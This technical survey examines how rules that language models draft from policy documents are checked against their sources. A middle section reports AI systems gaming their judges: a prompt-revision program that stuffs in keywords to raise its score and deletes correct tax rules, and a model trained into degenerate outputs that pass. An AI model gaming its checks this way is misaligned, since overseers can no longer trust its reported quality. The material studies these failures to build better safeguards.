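When a customer creates a set of rules from a document, AWS's service compares the two in both directions and automatically produces a fidelity report with two scores from 0 to 1. The coverage score indicates how well the rules cover the statements in the document, and the accuracy score indicates how faithfully the rules represent it. In February 2026, AWS announced in *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* that customers could review rules beside the text they came from.

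The report breaks the document into numbered atomic statements with line references. It lists the statements that support each rule and can give the rule its own accuracy score with a reason. The console shows how many rules and variables each statement supports. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* advises customers to look for statements with no rules or variables, since the translation may have missed those parts of the document. It also advises them to look for rules with no supporting statements, which the translator may have inferred. If customers edit a rule by hand, for example by changing 12 to 24, the old scores remain until they regenerate the report.

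AWS's documentation gives no formula for either score. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyFidelityReport*, the technical reference, defines each in a sentence or two. It does not specify whether a statement counts as covered when a rule cites it or only when the rules express all of it, or whether a statement counts if it supports only a variable. It also does not explain how the rules' individual scores combine into the overall accuracy score, what kind of program assigns them, or how often they are wrong. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyAtomicStatement* calls an atomic statement "single, indivisible" but does not explain how the service splits the text. The "up to 99% accuracy" advertised in the February announcement is for detecting correct chatbot responses.

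These gaps matter for the 24-month rule. Section 4 supports the rule, so the count beside section 4 would be one, and a customer looking for zeros would miss the problem. The rule's accuracy score might fall, but the documentation gives no way to predict by how much. The supporting text is probably the most useful part of the report, because a personnel manager who sees "more than 12 months" next to the 24-month rule will notice the difference.

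### Checks for Datalog rules and a test without a model

Palumbo and colleagues' system rewrites the policy as numbered requirements, each with a single condition for allowing, denying or changing an action. Every Datalog rule names the requirement it came from, and the system checks that each requirement has a rule and each rule has a requirement. This finds missing rules but not weak ones. To check that a rule is faithful to its requirement, a language model describes the rule without seeing the requirement, and the system compares the two. It looks for any difference in conditions, unlike a one-way entailment check, so it should flag a rule that has 24 in place of 12.

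Finally, they revised the rules until the decisions matched a language model's judgements on recorded conversations, or until they had attributed any remaining disagreement to a labelling error. They did this five times for an airline's customer-service policy and tested each version on three new tasks, with five attempts per task. Two versions and a hand-written policy succeeded every time. The worst version succeeded in 10 of 15 attempts.

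Seven of the eight failures were on one task, where the rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. The main mistake was requiring a reason covered by insurance for every cancellation, when the airline's policy requires one only if the customer is relying on travel insurance. The recorded conversations contained three attempted cancellations, and the judge had labelled all of them violations, so a rule that blocked every cancellation would have matched all three labels. Test cases therefore need to include actions that the policy permits. The test was small, but it shows that an over-strict rule can go undetected even when every requirement has a rule and a model has compared the rules with the requirements.

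*Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) tests coverage with a simple text comparison. The system uses a language model to find passages that give instructions, then turns them into rules with a condition, an action and a quotation from the source. An ordinary program keeps a rule only if its quotation matches the document exactly or has a similarity score above 0.85. It counts a passage as covered if some rule's quotation overlaps at least half of the passage's characters. Uncovered passages go back to the model for another attempt, and if that fails, the program logs them and leaves them out of the rule set.

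This test takes little computation, is repeatable, and can remove rules with invented sources. On Wikipedia's neutrality policy, the system corrected 68.2% of 107 biased sentences with this step and 64.5% without it, a difference of only four sentences. But the program never compares a rule's condition with its quotation. A 24-month rule that quotes section 4 word for word would pass both tests. The half-passage threshold can also hide a missing condition. In "Staff may work from home on Fridays if their manager agrees", the words before "if" make up 59% of the characters, so a rule that quotes only those words counts as covering the passage.

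### What the reverse test misses

Splitting the document can change its meaning. A program might wrongly split section 4 into "Full-time employees are eligible for parental leave" and "Employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible for parental leave". The correct rule entails neither, so the test would report two missing requirements, and adding rules for them would give leave to people who meet only one of the conditions. Sun and colleagues prompt the model to keep joint conditions together and to leave exceptions attached to the rules they limit.

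That instruction works only if the model sees both parts. Section 19 is far from section 4, so a program that splits one page at a time would produce a statement granting leave to all full-time staff with enough service. The repaired rule correctly leaves out fixed-term staff, so it doesn't express that statement, and a strict test would mark the rule as incomplete. *Executable Governance for AI* reports a related problem at shorter range. The model omitted details from neighbouring sentences when it was given one sentence at a time, and whole paragraphs worked better. Even so, the system missed some conditions outside the passage and misread some cross-references.

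Much of a handbook is company history and other background that contains no rules. If 30 of 40 statements are requirements and the formal rules express all 30, the formula gives a coverage of 0.75. Deleting the other 10 statements would raise it to 1 without changing any rule. A low score may therefore be harmless, and scores for different documents are hard to compare. To correct for this, someone has to mark which statements are requirements, and also keep definitions that affect who a rule covers.

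AWS recommends removing irrelevant text before creating the rules and suggests having a language model rewrite complicated documents as a list of if-then statements, but warns that the model may drop important exceptions. If the rewritten list omits section 19 and then becomes the source document, the exception is missing from both the rules and the text that the fidelity report compares them with, so the scores could be perfect despite the loss. Customers can repeat the comparison with the original handbook by supplying it through AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyGenerateFidelityReportContent*, which accepts up to five documents for a new report.

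## How often the check errs, and what happens when rules are revised to pass it

An entailment check can pass a wrong rule or flag a correct one. Habib and colleagues measured how often each error occurred in their access-control system, using 714 sentences from the requirements documents of a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference-management system. An open model, Qwen3.8-27B, turned the sentences into 1,148 rules, and checking them all took about three minutes on a server with two consumer graphics cards.

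The check combines a judge with five tests that use no language model. The judge is Qwen3.8-27B again, in a separate call. It compares each rule's template-written sentence with the source sentence and uses the two sentences before the source sentence only as context. If only an earlier sentence supports the rule, the judge should report a mismatch. One source sentence may contain several rules, so the template-written sentence has to match only one of them.

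Three of the model-free tests look for a duty whose trigger repeats its own response, a permission whose action is a verb such as "has" or "is", and an empty source sentence. The other two look for a common mistake in which the translator records only that one thing contains another, for instance that the system contains a list, and omits a permission or duty. There should be one if the source sentence has a word such as "may" or "must", or a phrase such as "is presented with". The judge can't catch this mistake because there is no permission or duty to render.

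### Planted errors and real errors

The researchers first tested the judge alone on errors that they or their earlier project had planted in existing rules.

| Planted error | Found | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Permission turned into a ban, or the reverse | 100% | 120 |
| Duty with the wrong response | 100% | 50 |
| Different resource | 98.3% | 120 |
| Different person or role | 95.0% | 120 |
| Resource broader than the sentence allows | 90.8% | 120 |
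| Different action | 86.7% | 120 |
| All | 94.6% | 650 |

The judge also flagged 31 of 691 rules that the researchers had left unchanged (4.5%). It flagged 14 of 610 permissions and 2 of 23 prohibitions, but 15 of 58 duties. Many of the flagged duties seem to be real mistakes in the reference rules. In one, a message goes to the system, but in the source sentence it goes to the authors. Some of the errors the judge missed may not be errors. For example, one source sentence is about "notifications of acceptance and rejection", and it still supports the rule when "notification" is replaced with "acceptance".

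In another way, the planted errors were easy to detect. For most kinds, the wrong name shared no word with the original and did not appear in the source sentence. None of the six kinds dropped a condition, as the parental-leave rule does when it omits fixed-term staff.

The real errors are a better test. Habib and colleagues had marked 31 of the 714 outputs as wrong. The full check sent 75 sentences to a reviewer, including 26 of those 31 (84%). Of the other 49, 24 had a minor problem and 25 were correct.

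The simple tests found many of the errors. The check caught 17 of the 18 errors in which the translator had recorded only a containment, mainly through the two tests designed for them. The test for phrases such as "is presented with" flagged 11 sentences, 10 of which were errors. The check also caught nine of the other 13 errors, including one from an empty source sentence, which another simple test looks for. About eight errors therefore probably needed the judge, so the 84% of errors the check found is a poor estimate of the judge's own accuracy.

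All five errors the check missed were well-formed rules that stayed close to the wording of their source. Three had lost a condition, and one named the wrong object. The fifth came from a list item, "a descriptive name for the instructions", whose permission appeared only in an earlier sentence. Only four of the 31 errors involved a lost condition, and the check missed three of them. These numbers are very small, but a model that relies on word overlap would be expected to make this mistake. The researchers conclude that finding such errors requires a check that compares a rule's conditions and names with the source sentence.

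These results come from premises of at most three sentences, so they don't show how the judge would handle a long handbook. The rule format cannot express quantities, so the test contained nothing like `tenureMonths > 12`. The researchers marked the outputs themselves, with a model's help, and the results depend heavily on where they drew the line between a minor problem and an error. If the 133 outputs with minor problems had counted as errors, the check would have found 50 of 164, or 30%.

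### What a flag is worth

Of the 75 flagged sentences, 26 (35%) contained an error, and two-thirds had at least a minor problem. A reviewer can usually deal with a flag quickly. When the judge caught a planted rule whose resource was too broad, its one-line reason included both the wrong resource and the right one in 81% of cases.

Among the 639 unflagged sentences, five contained an error, which is 0.8%, compared with 4.3% of all sentences before the check. That sounds safe for a single rule but less so for a whole policy. If errors are independent, the chance that 100 unflagged sentences contain at least one is:

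1 − (1 − 5/639)^100 ≈ 0.54

Without the check, the same calculation gives 99%. The 54% is uncertain because it rests on only five missed errors. Across the 95% confidence interval for the error rate, it ranges from 22% to 84%. Real errors also tend to cluster, because a translator that misreads a recurring phrase will get every sentence containing it wrong. Clustering makes an error-free policy more likely, but it also means that a policy with errors will have more of them.

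The share of flags that point to an error, 35% here, depends on how often the translator errs. The check flagged 84% of the wrong outputs and 7% of the others (49 of 683). If those two rates stayed the same, about 11% of flags would point to an error with a translator that erred on 1% of sentences, and about 75% with one that erred on 20%. As translators improve, reviewers will see mostly false alarms and may start to approve flagged rules without reading them carefully.

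### When the judge shares the translator's mistakes

The judge missed 5.4% of the planted errors, but the full check missed four of the 13 real errors that were not containment mistakes. One possible reason is that the same model made the real errors and judged them. A model that misreads a clause while translating it may misread it again while judging. For example, a translator might take "worked here for more than 12 months" to mean total service when the employer meant continuous service. A judge that reads the phrase the same way will accept the rule.

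Habib and colleagues repeated the check with a judge from another developer, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. This run found 24 of the 31 errors, compared with 26 for the run with Qwen. Together the two runs found 27, so the second judge added little, catching only one of the five errors that Qwen missed. Some overlap in the missed errors is inevitable because both runs used the same simple tests, which left only about 14 errors for either judge to miss. If the judges had missed errors among those 14 independently, they would have shared two or three misses. They shared four, which is weak evidence that they tend to miss the same errors.

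Larger studies find the same pattern in other tasks. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself or its own family. Better solvers were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families, and checking across families brought the largest gains.

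Switching to a model from another developer does not remove the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to reason at length. Possible causes include overly literal reading, similar training, and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers.

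The same concern applies to tests written by a model. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* generates unit tests from the same extracted components as the policy, so a wrong component can produce both a wrong rule and a test that the wrong rule passes. In planned work, a separate model or a person would write the tests.

### Revising rules until they pass

In the system from Habib and colleagues, a person reviews every flag, so a false rejection wastes only the reviewer's time. Many newer systems have no human reviewer. Instead, a model rewrites the rejected rule and the system checks it again, repeating until the rule passes or the attempts run out.

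Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a loop of this kind for rules in Cedar, AWS's access-control language. Gemini 3 Pro writes the rules. A program checks their syntax and looks for contradictions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash compares their meaning with the original instructions. Feedback from both checks goes to Gemini 3 Pro. The two models come from the same developer, so they may share errors. The researchers tested the finished rules on recorded runs of a medical-records agent. Among ordinary runs that already had hand-written safeguards, the agent tried to write to a record in 86, and the rules blocked 85 of those. The researchers attribute the high blocking rates to broad coverage of the policy, but rules that were too strict would give the same result.

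In *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a person or a model first approves small pieces of formal policy, one requirement at a time, and these define a fixed target. Another model then writes the full policy and revises it until a solver confirms that it meets the target. Of 197 policies that passed, 19 differed from an independently written reference, and in all 19 cases the target was wrong. Further revisions could not have corrected those errors, because the model writing the policy cannot change the target.

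A loop that revises rules until a fallible judge accepts them can turn a correct rule into a wrong one. Suppose the parental-leave rule correctly excludes fixed-term staff, but the judge is given only section 4 of the handbook, which does not mention fixed-term contracts. The rule still follows from section 4, because it grants leave to fewer people than section 4 does, but the judge wrongly rejects it because the exception is not in the text. The writer then deletes `(not isFixedTerm)`. The judge compares the new rule with section 4 and returns "entailed", which is correct for that text. The loop stops, leaving a rule that wrongly grants leave to fixed-term staff.

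Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, give a mathematical account of such loops. They call a rejection a "positive", so their "false positive" is a false rejection and their "false negative" is a false acceptance. Their first result concerns a loop that tries a fixed series of candidate rules and returns the first to pass every check. Let w be the share of problems for which it returns a wrong rule, and c the share for which it returns a correct one. For the remaining problems, no candidate passes. Someone then adds another check, which rejects a share f of the correct rules that the old loop returned and accepts a share m of the wrong ones. The new share of wrong rules, w′, satisfies:

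m·w ≤ w′ ≤ w + c·f

The lower limit holds because, if the added check accepts a wrong rule that the old loop returned, the new loop stops at the same rule, since every earlier candidate had already failed. The upper limit holds because a new wrong result can arise only when the added check rejects a correct rule that the old loop returned and the new loop moves on to a later, wrong candidate.

Suppose c = 0.80, w = 0.10, f = 0.05 and m = 0.20. The lower limit is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, and the upper limit is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.14. The loop reaches 0.02 if every wrong rule that the new check rejects is replaced by a correct one or by none. It reaches 0.14 if every rejected rule, right or wrong, is replaced by a wrong rule that passes. A check that catches 80% of the errors could leave the organisation with more wrong rules than before. This cannot happen if the check never rejects a correct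 rule, because f is then zero and w′ cannot exceed w.

If a loop had replaced the human reviewer in the access-control study, the final share of wrong outputs would have been between 0.7% and 11.2%. Before the check, 31 of the 714 outputs would have been wrong (w = 4.3%). The check would have passed five of those 31 and wrongly rejected 49 acceptable outputs. The formula assumes that adding the check doesn't change the candidates, but a real writer reads the check's feedback and may produce better or worse candidates because of it.

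The second result concerns correct first drafts that end up wrong, as in the fixed-term example. A revision loop stops as soon as a rule passes, so this can happen only if some check rejects the correct draft. The share of problems that start correct and end wrong therefore cannot exceed the share of correct first drafts that the checks reject. An organisation can estimate this limit before revising anything by having someone mark a sample of first drafts.

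A false rejection causes harm only if the loop also keeps the bad revision. Xu and colleagues identify three ways this can happen. The revision may change something that no check examines, the relevant judges may fail to detect the change, or the loop may overrule a judge that flagged the problem because another goal, such as valid syntax, takes priority.

### What revision did in experiments

Xu and colleagues tested their theory on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of reasoning problems in English. DeepSeek-V4-Flash translated each problem into a formal language and could revise its translation up to five times. A theorem prover checked the translation's form. GPT-5.4-mini checked whether each symbol had a source, whether each statement matched the original, whether anything was missing, and whether the conclusion followed. The table gives averages over three runs, as percentages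 of all problems. "Fixed" means the first draft was wrong and the final version was correct, and "broken" means the opposite.

| Dataset | Fixed | Broken | Correct first drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet (university mathematics) | 32.1% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| miniF2F (competition mathematics) | 14.9% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| e-SNLI (everyday sentences) | 9.7% | 3.7% | 32.3% |
| ProntoQA (logic puzzles) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 15.5% |

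Revision helped most in mathematics, where the prover had rejected many first drafts for errors of form. On the e-SNLI problems, which are closer to policy text, the checks rejected a correct first draft in nearly a third of all problems, and revision broke more than one translation for every three it fixed. The table relies on a separate model to judge which translations were faithful, and on e-SNLI that model agreed with people only about 70% of the time. When people marked 25 of the e-SNLI problems, they found that revision had fixed four translations and broken two, so the general pattern holds.

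The researchers traced eight broken e-SNLI translations to the revision that caused the damage. No judge had reported a new error in any of them. In one, the writer tried to repair a gap in the reasoning by adding a premise that someone was human, which the source did not contain. The researchers could trace five breaks in the mathematics problems. In two of these, a judge objected, but the loop kept the revision because it satisfied the prover better.

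Among the revisions that the loop kept, every new error that the statement judge found came from an attempt to fix types, reasoning or syntax. A policy translator should therefore rerun the entailment check after correcting a type error, even if the rule had already passed.

Removing only the judge that compares individual statements with their source raised the share of e-SNLI translations that passed from 50% to 85%, and the share that passed but were wrong from 11% to 28%. The share of correct translations hardly changed, going from 63% to 62%. The judge helped separate good translations from bad ones but did little to help the writer produce better ones. For a policy, this is a reason to send rejected rules to a person instead of revising them automatically.

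Whether revision is worthwhile also depends on how many of the flagged rules are really wrong. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, derives a simple condition. Let π be the share of flagged rules that are wrong, R the chance that revision repairs a wrong rule, and D the chance that it damages a correct one. Revision does more good than harm if:

π > D / (R + D)

If 35% of flagged outputs are wrong, as in the access-control study, repairs will outnumber new errors only if revision is nearly twice as likely to repair a wrong output as to damage a correct one. For the 75 flagged sentences, R = 0.6 and D = 0.2 would mean about 16 repairs and 10 new errors. If R were only 0.3, there would be about eight repairs and the same 10 new errors. Hegde tested the idea on school mathematics with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a weak model from 2023 that repaired only 12% of its wrong answers. Current models should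 do much better, but the same condition applies to them.

### How repeated attempts exploit the judge

Each extra attempt gives a wrong rule another chance to pass. If the translator never gets a difficult clause right, and the judge accepts 20% of wrong rules, the chance that a wrong rule passes within five attempts is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Within 20 attempts it is 99%. This assumes that the judge's errors on successive attempts are independent. A judge may reject a particular mistake every time, but a translator that rewords the rule on each attempt may find a version that the judge accepts.

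*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains why later acceptances are less reliable. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so the remaining ones are mostly hard, and an answer accepted later is more likely to be wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 clauses are easy and 100 are hard. The translator gets the easy ones right 95% of the time and the hard ones 10% of the time. The judge accepts 95% of correct rules and 20% of wrong ones, and the attempts are independent.

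| Attempt | Rules accepted | Wrong rules among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 849 | 27 | 3% |
| 2 | 92 | 14 | 15% |
| 3 | 21 | 10 | 46% |
| 4 | 11 | 7 | 62% |

The judge is equally accurate on every attempt, but by the fourth attempt, most of the rules it accepts are wrong. An organisation should therefore record how many attempts each rule took and have a person read any rules that needed more than one or two.

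Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote does not necessarily help. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a writer is right 40% of the time. The judge always accepts 90% of the correct answers and always rejects the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% are deceptive, and the judge has a 75% chance of accepting each of these on any call. For the other wrong answers, the chance is 5%. With a single call per answer, at most 56% of accepted answers are correct. With a majority vote over many calls, the deceptive answers always pass, and the figure falls to 50%.

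The pressure is stronger when the writer can learn what the judge scores highly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is a field report, based on small test sets, on several months of automatic prompt revision for systems that review contracts and check legal compliance. One program kept rewriting a reviewer's instructions to earn a better score from a judge, which compared the reviewer's explanations with those of human experts. Explanations containing certain keywords scored higher, so the program made the reviewer put them in every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the reviewer was no better at finding defects. In another case, a data error had labelled a faulty contract as compliant, and the program deleted correct tax rules from the instructions to match the label.

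Training can have the same effect. *FormaRL* (2025) describes a model rewarded for formal statements that passed both a syntax check and a language model's check of their meaning. Without the meaning check, the model learned to produce the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. Without the syntax check, it learned to copy the original English into its answer, which passed the meaning check but formalised nothing. With both checks, the researchers found no sign that the model was exploiting the meaning check.

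The easiest way to make a policy rule pass an entailment judge is to weaken it, for instance by adding conditions until the handbook supports what remains. A revision loop that rewards only entailment will therefore favour weak rules even if the judge never makes a mistake, so it also needs a coverage test that penalises weakening.

### Keeping revision under control

The simplest safeguard is a limit on attempts. Wahi allows three attempts to fix each kind of rejection, then restores the last good version. Vatsa and colleagues allow 20 by default and return no policy if none passes. Their limit can be higher because a solver makes the final decision, and repeated attempts don't make a solver accept a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues found that allowing all five revisions on every problem, instead of stopping when progress stalled, barely changed the number of translations that passed. On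 e-SNLI, the writer had already begun to repeat earlier translations by the second revision.

Using a separate judge for the final verdict also helps, because the writer has had no chance to adapt to it. *ReForm* (2025) trained a translator of mathematics with one judge, evaluated it with another, and compared the second judge's results with human review. People accepted 86.1% of the translations on one dataset and 69.4% on the other, while the judge accepted 87.7% and 65.6%. These close totals are encouraging, though the people and the judge could still have disagreed about individual translations. If the first reviewer still objects to the model's reading of the requirements after three rounds, Vatsa and colleagues bring in a reviewer from a different model family.

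Tests that use no model should be able to overrule the judge. Wahi has a program check every proposed change before a model sees it, and no model can reverse a rejection. Wahi also plants cases that a system can't pass without access to the answers, so a perfect score means the answers have leaked. For a policy, the program could check that a revised rule still contains every number and exception from the earlier version, and send the rule to a person if any are missing. This would have caught the deletion of `(not isFixedTerm)`.

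None of these measures shows how many wrong rules remain, so a person has to read some of the rules that passed. From the start, Wahi withholds part of each larger test set from the models that propose changes. In the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases that guided the revisions and by 10.5 on the 19 held back, which suggests a real improvement, although 19 cases are few. An organisation can do the same with its own policy by drawing a random sample of accepted rules after the last revision and having someone compare the formulas with the handbook. If that person finds no errors in 100 rules, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. If the writer receives the results as feedback, someone should draw a new sample afterwards, because the writer could adapt to the reviewer as well.

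## Comparing the sentence check with checks by a logic solver

A solver is attractive for checking formal rules because it doesn't make errors in interpreting formulas. But it can only compare formulas with other formulas, and the source document is in English, so the check needs a second formula. Researchers have obtained one from the rendered sentence, from several separate translations of the same text, and from a hand-written grammar of English.

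### The round trip

Amrollahi and colleagues translate in a circle, with a fresh model call for each translation.

1. A language model turns a source sentence, x, into a formula.
2. The model turns the formula back into a sentence, x′, without seeing x.
3. The model turns x′ into a second formula, without seeing the first.
4. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent.

A solver searches for values of the variables that make a formula true. It returns SAT ("satisfiable") if such values exist and UNSAT if they don't. To compare two formulas, F and G, the system gives the solver the claim that they differ:

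`(not (= F G))`

UNSAT means no combination of values makes one formula true and the other false, so F and G are equivalent. SAT means they differ in at least one case, which the solver can display. Suppose F is the original parental-leave rule, with `(> tenureMonths 12)`, and G is the same rule with `(> tenureMonths 24)`. The solver returns SAT and might show a full-time employee with 18 months' service who is not eligible. That case violates F but not G. If G has `(>= tenureMonths 13)` instead, the solver returns UNSAT, because `tenureMonths` is a whole number.

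The solver compares F only with G, never with x. If steps 2 and 3 are accurate, G will match F even when F is wrong. For example, if F has 6 in place of 12, step 2 produces a sentence about 6 months, and step 3 turns that sentence into a formula with a 6. Strictly, a mismatch shows only that step 2 or step 3 went wrong, or that x′ was ambiguous. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that round trips, which translators have long used for quality control, are not always a reliable guide to the first translation.

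The round trip catches one error that the sentence check misses. If the first formula has a reversed arrow and the model silently corrects it in the sentence, the second formula will have the arrow the right way round, and the solver will find the mismatch. The table assumes a perfect judge and, except in the last row, an accurate step 3.

| What went wrong | Source entails sentence? | Entailment in both directions? | Round trip |
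|---|---|---|---|
| 12 became 6, and the sentence says 6 | flags | flags | passes |
| 12 became 24, and the sentence says 24 | passes | flags | passes |
| The arrow is reversed, but the sentence corrects it | passes | passes | flags |
| Only the second formula is wrong | passes | passes | flags |

In the last row, the round trip flags a correct rule.

### Equivalence before and after repair

Amrollahi and colleagues tested the method on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. The models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each translated both sets, using a fixed list of predicates for each subject. When the two formulas differed, a language model examined both formulas and both sentences and identified the first step that had lost meaning. The system repaired that step, reran the later ones and tested again, up to three times.

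| Rules | Translator | Equivalent before repair | Equivalent after repair | After repair, with Claude diagnosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude | 44.7% | 85.3% | same |
| Traffic | GPT | 61.3% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude | 62.3% | 85.7% | same |
| Wildlife | GPT | 67.1% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

GPT was poor at locating faults. It attributed the fault to the first translation (step 1) in 83% of attempts on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules. The prompt had told it to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When the researchers asked it to consider all three steps together, the share of first diagnoses that attributed the fault to step 1 fell from 84% to 9% on traffic rules. For GPT, starting again from the source sentence worked slightly better than repair guided by its own diagnoses.

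Repair can increase agreement without making the rules more accurate, because the system can reach agreement by changing the first formula, the sentence or the second formula. If it wrongly attributes an error to step 1, it may change a correct rule, a risk in any revision loop with an imperfect check.

### Scoring entailment in both directions

As a separate test, the researchers compared x with x′ using BART-large, a classifier trained on MultiNLI. The classifier played no part in the repairs. It gave two entailment scores:

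E→ = P(entailed | x, x′)

E← = P(entailed | x′, x)

The text just after the bar is the premise, so E→ is the ordinary entailment check and E← reverses it. A reliable classifier would give a rule that requires more than 24 months' service a high E→ and a low E←, because the rule follows from section 4 but doesn't entail it.

Amrollahi and colleagues also computed contradiction scores in both directions and sorted each pair of sentences into one of six categories. They applied the tests below from top to bottom and assigned each pair to the first category whose test it met. The last two columns give each category's share of the rules after repair.

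| Category | Test | Formulas equivalent | Not shown equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Either contradiction score is at least 0.6 | 6.1% | 13.2% |
| Equivalent | Both entailment scores are at least 0.7 and both contradiction scores are below 0.2 | 42.4% | 38.4% |
| Strengthened | E→ is at least 0.6 and E← is below 0.4 | 21.7% | 15.5% |
| Weakened | E← is at least 0.6 and E→ is below 0.4 | 10.7% | 9.7% |
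| Related | Both entailment scores are at least 0.3 and both contradiction scores are below 0.3 | 9.0% | 7.7% |
| Unrelated | Everything else | 10.0% | 15.5% |

The name "strengthened" can mislead, because the category includes rules that are logically weaker than their source, such as the 24-month rule.

"Strengthened" was more common among rules whose formulas agreed, which is unexpected if the label indicates an error. The researchers attribute this to the wordiness of the rendered sentences, which repeat the predicate names. For example, a statute might mention "a driver on a highway" where the rendered sentence describes a person who operates a vehicle that is on a roadway of a certain kind at a certain time. The classifier apparently treats the extra phrases as extra conditions. It predicts that the source entails the longer sentence but not the reverse. Sentences written from templates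 are often wordy too, so a check that requires entailment in both directions could reject many correct rules because of their wording.

The researchers counted a rule as having drifted if its category was "contradiction" or "unrelated". Of the rules with equivalent formulas, 16.2% had drifted, compared with 28.7% of the rest. These figures combine 14 sets of results, which cover the same 227 rules with different models and repair methods, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,585 independent verdicts would be. The gap existed before any repair, when the rates were 15.1% and 24.1%.

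However, the researchers chose those two categories because they were clearly more common when the formulas disagreed, so some of the gap results from that choice. If every category except "equivalent" counts as a problem, the figures are nearly the same, at 57.6% and 61.6%. The solver's and classifier's results agree somewhat on the worst cases but very little on the others.

### Rules that resisted repair

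For 26 of the rules, no repair method could make the formulas agree in at least one combination of subject and model. The researchers found four recurring causes.

- The list of predicates lacked one that the rule needed, so steps 1 and 3 chose different substitutes.
- The rule had several conditions, and the two formulas grouped "and" and "or" differently.
- The rule suspended a duty in certain circumstances. The model described this exception as a positive statement, and the second formula then had the opposite meaning.
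- A number depended on something else, as when a speed limit varies with the type of road, and one of the translations dropped the dependency.

A handbook might contain the sentence "The duty to give four weeks' notice does not apply to employees who are ill." A correct formula is `(=> isIll (not noticeRequired))`. If the model describes this formula as "The notice rule concerns employees who are ill", the second formula may become `(=> isIll noticeRequired)`. The solver then correctly reports a mismatch, even though the first formula was right. Policies contain many exceptions, so such rejections could be common.

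The solver's counterexample helps a reviewer who can't read either formula. A personnel manager, for example, can still say whether an employee who is ill has to give notice, and that answer identifies the formula that matches the policy. The manager doesn't need to know which translation step failed.

### What a human reader found

A member of the researchers' own group, who has training in formal methods, also read 25 source rules alongside the formulas Claude had written. This reader did not know the solver's verdicts.

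| Solver's verdict | Faithful | One detail wrong | Seriously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Not equivalent | 8 | 3 | 0 |

One of the 14 rules that passed the round trip had a fault. The method can miss such a fault when it appears in both formulas. For instance, if the first translation drops a condition, the sentence and the second formula will lack it too, and the solver will report a match.

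Of the 11 rules that failed, eight were fully faithful, so discarding every failing rule would have removed mostly good ones. Three of the four faulty rules were among the failures, but the sample is tiny. If the solver's verdict were unrelated to faithfulness, at least three of the four would still fall there by chance about 21% of the time. The reader also marked which step first lost meaning in each of the 11 failing cases and agreed with the system's diagnosis in seven.

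The human study also casts doubt on the two-way entailment scores. The classifier labelled only 42% of the rules with matching formulas as equivalent to their source, while the reader judged 13 of 14 such rules faithful. The researchers did not report the classifier's scores for those 14 rules, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the classifier's rejections were due to wording.

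### Several independent translations

In a round trip, the second formula depends on the first, so a fault in the first can pass to the second. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, which avoids this by making every translation from the original text. When a chatbot answers a customer, three language models separately translate the answer into conditions and a conclusion, using the variables in the policy's rules. A solver then compares the translations. The confidence in each translation is the share of the three that logically support it, and by default the system continues only if all three do. The solver then tests whether the answer follows from the policy's rules.

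The researchers measured soundness as:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all answers tested)

Recall is the share of valid answers that the system approved. The test had 522 answers to questions about short policy documents, and the published counts add up to three judgements per answer.

| Method | Soundness | Recall | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all must agree | 99.2% | 15.6% | 163 | 13 |
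| Three translations, two must agree | 98.7% | 20.3% | 213 | 21 |
| One translation | 98.6% | 31.7% | 332 | 22 |
| Three language-model judges, all must agree | 98.3% | 29.0% | 304 | 26 |

A system can raise its soundness score by approving fewer answers, and one that approved nothing would score 100%. Requiring three translations to agree reduced the number of wrong approvals mainly by reducing approvals of every kind. Approved answers were no more likely to be correct, since 7.4% of approvals were wrong with this requirement, compared with 6.2% for a single translation. The solver with a single translation made 22 wrong approvals, only slightly fewer than the 26 made by the three language-model judges, and recall was similar.

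The system translates the chatbot's answer three times but the policy only once, so it has no check on the policy's rules unless a person reviews them. Bayless and colleagues studied such a review for an airline's refund policy. After reviewers spent several hours revising the rules, wrong approvals fell from two to none in 62 test cases, and recall rose from 25.0% to 45.5%. The reviewers had seen about two-thirds of the tests while revising, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

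Many of the faults the researchers corrected were missing exceptions like the one in section 19. The airline's document first denies refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, but later grants them to passengers who were denied boarding. The translator had turned both passages into absolute rules. When the researchers tested a question about denied boarding, the solver found the situation impossible and listed the two conflicting rules. It would have found no conflict if the translator had skipped the later passage.

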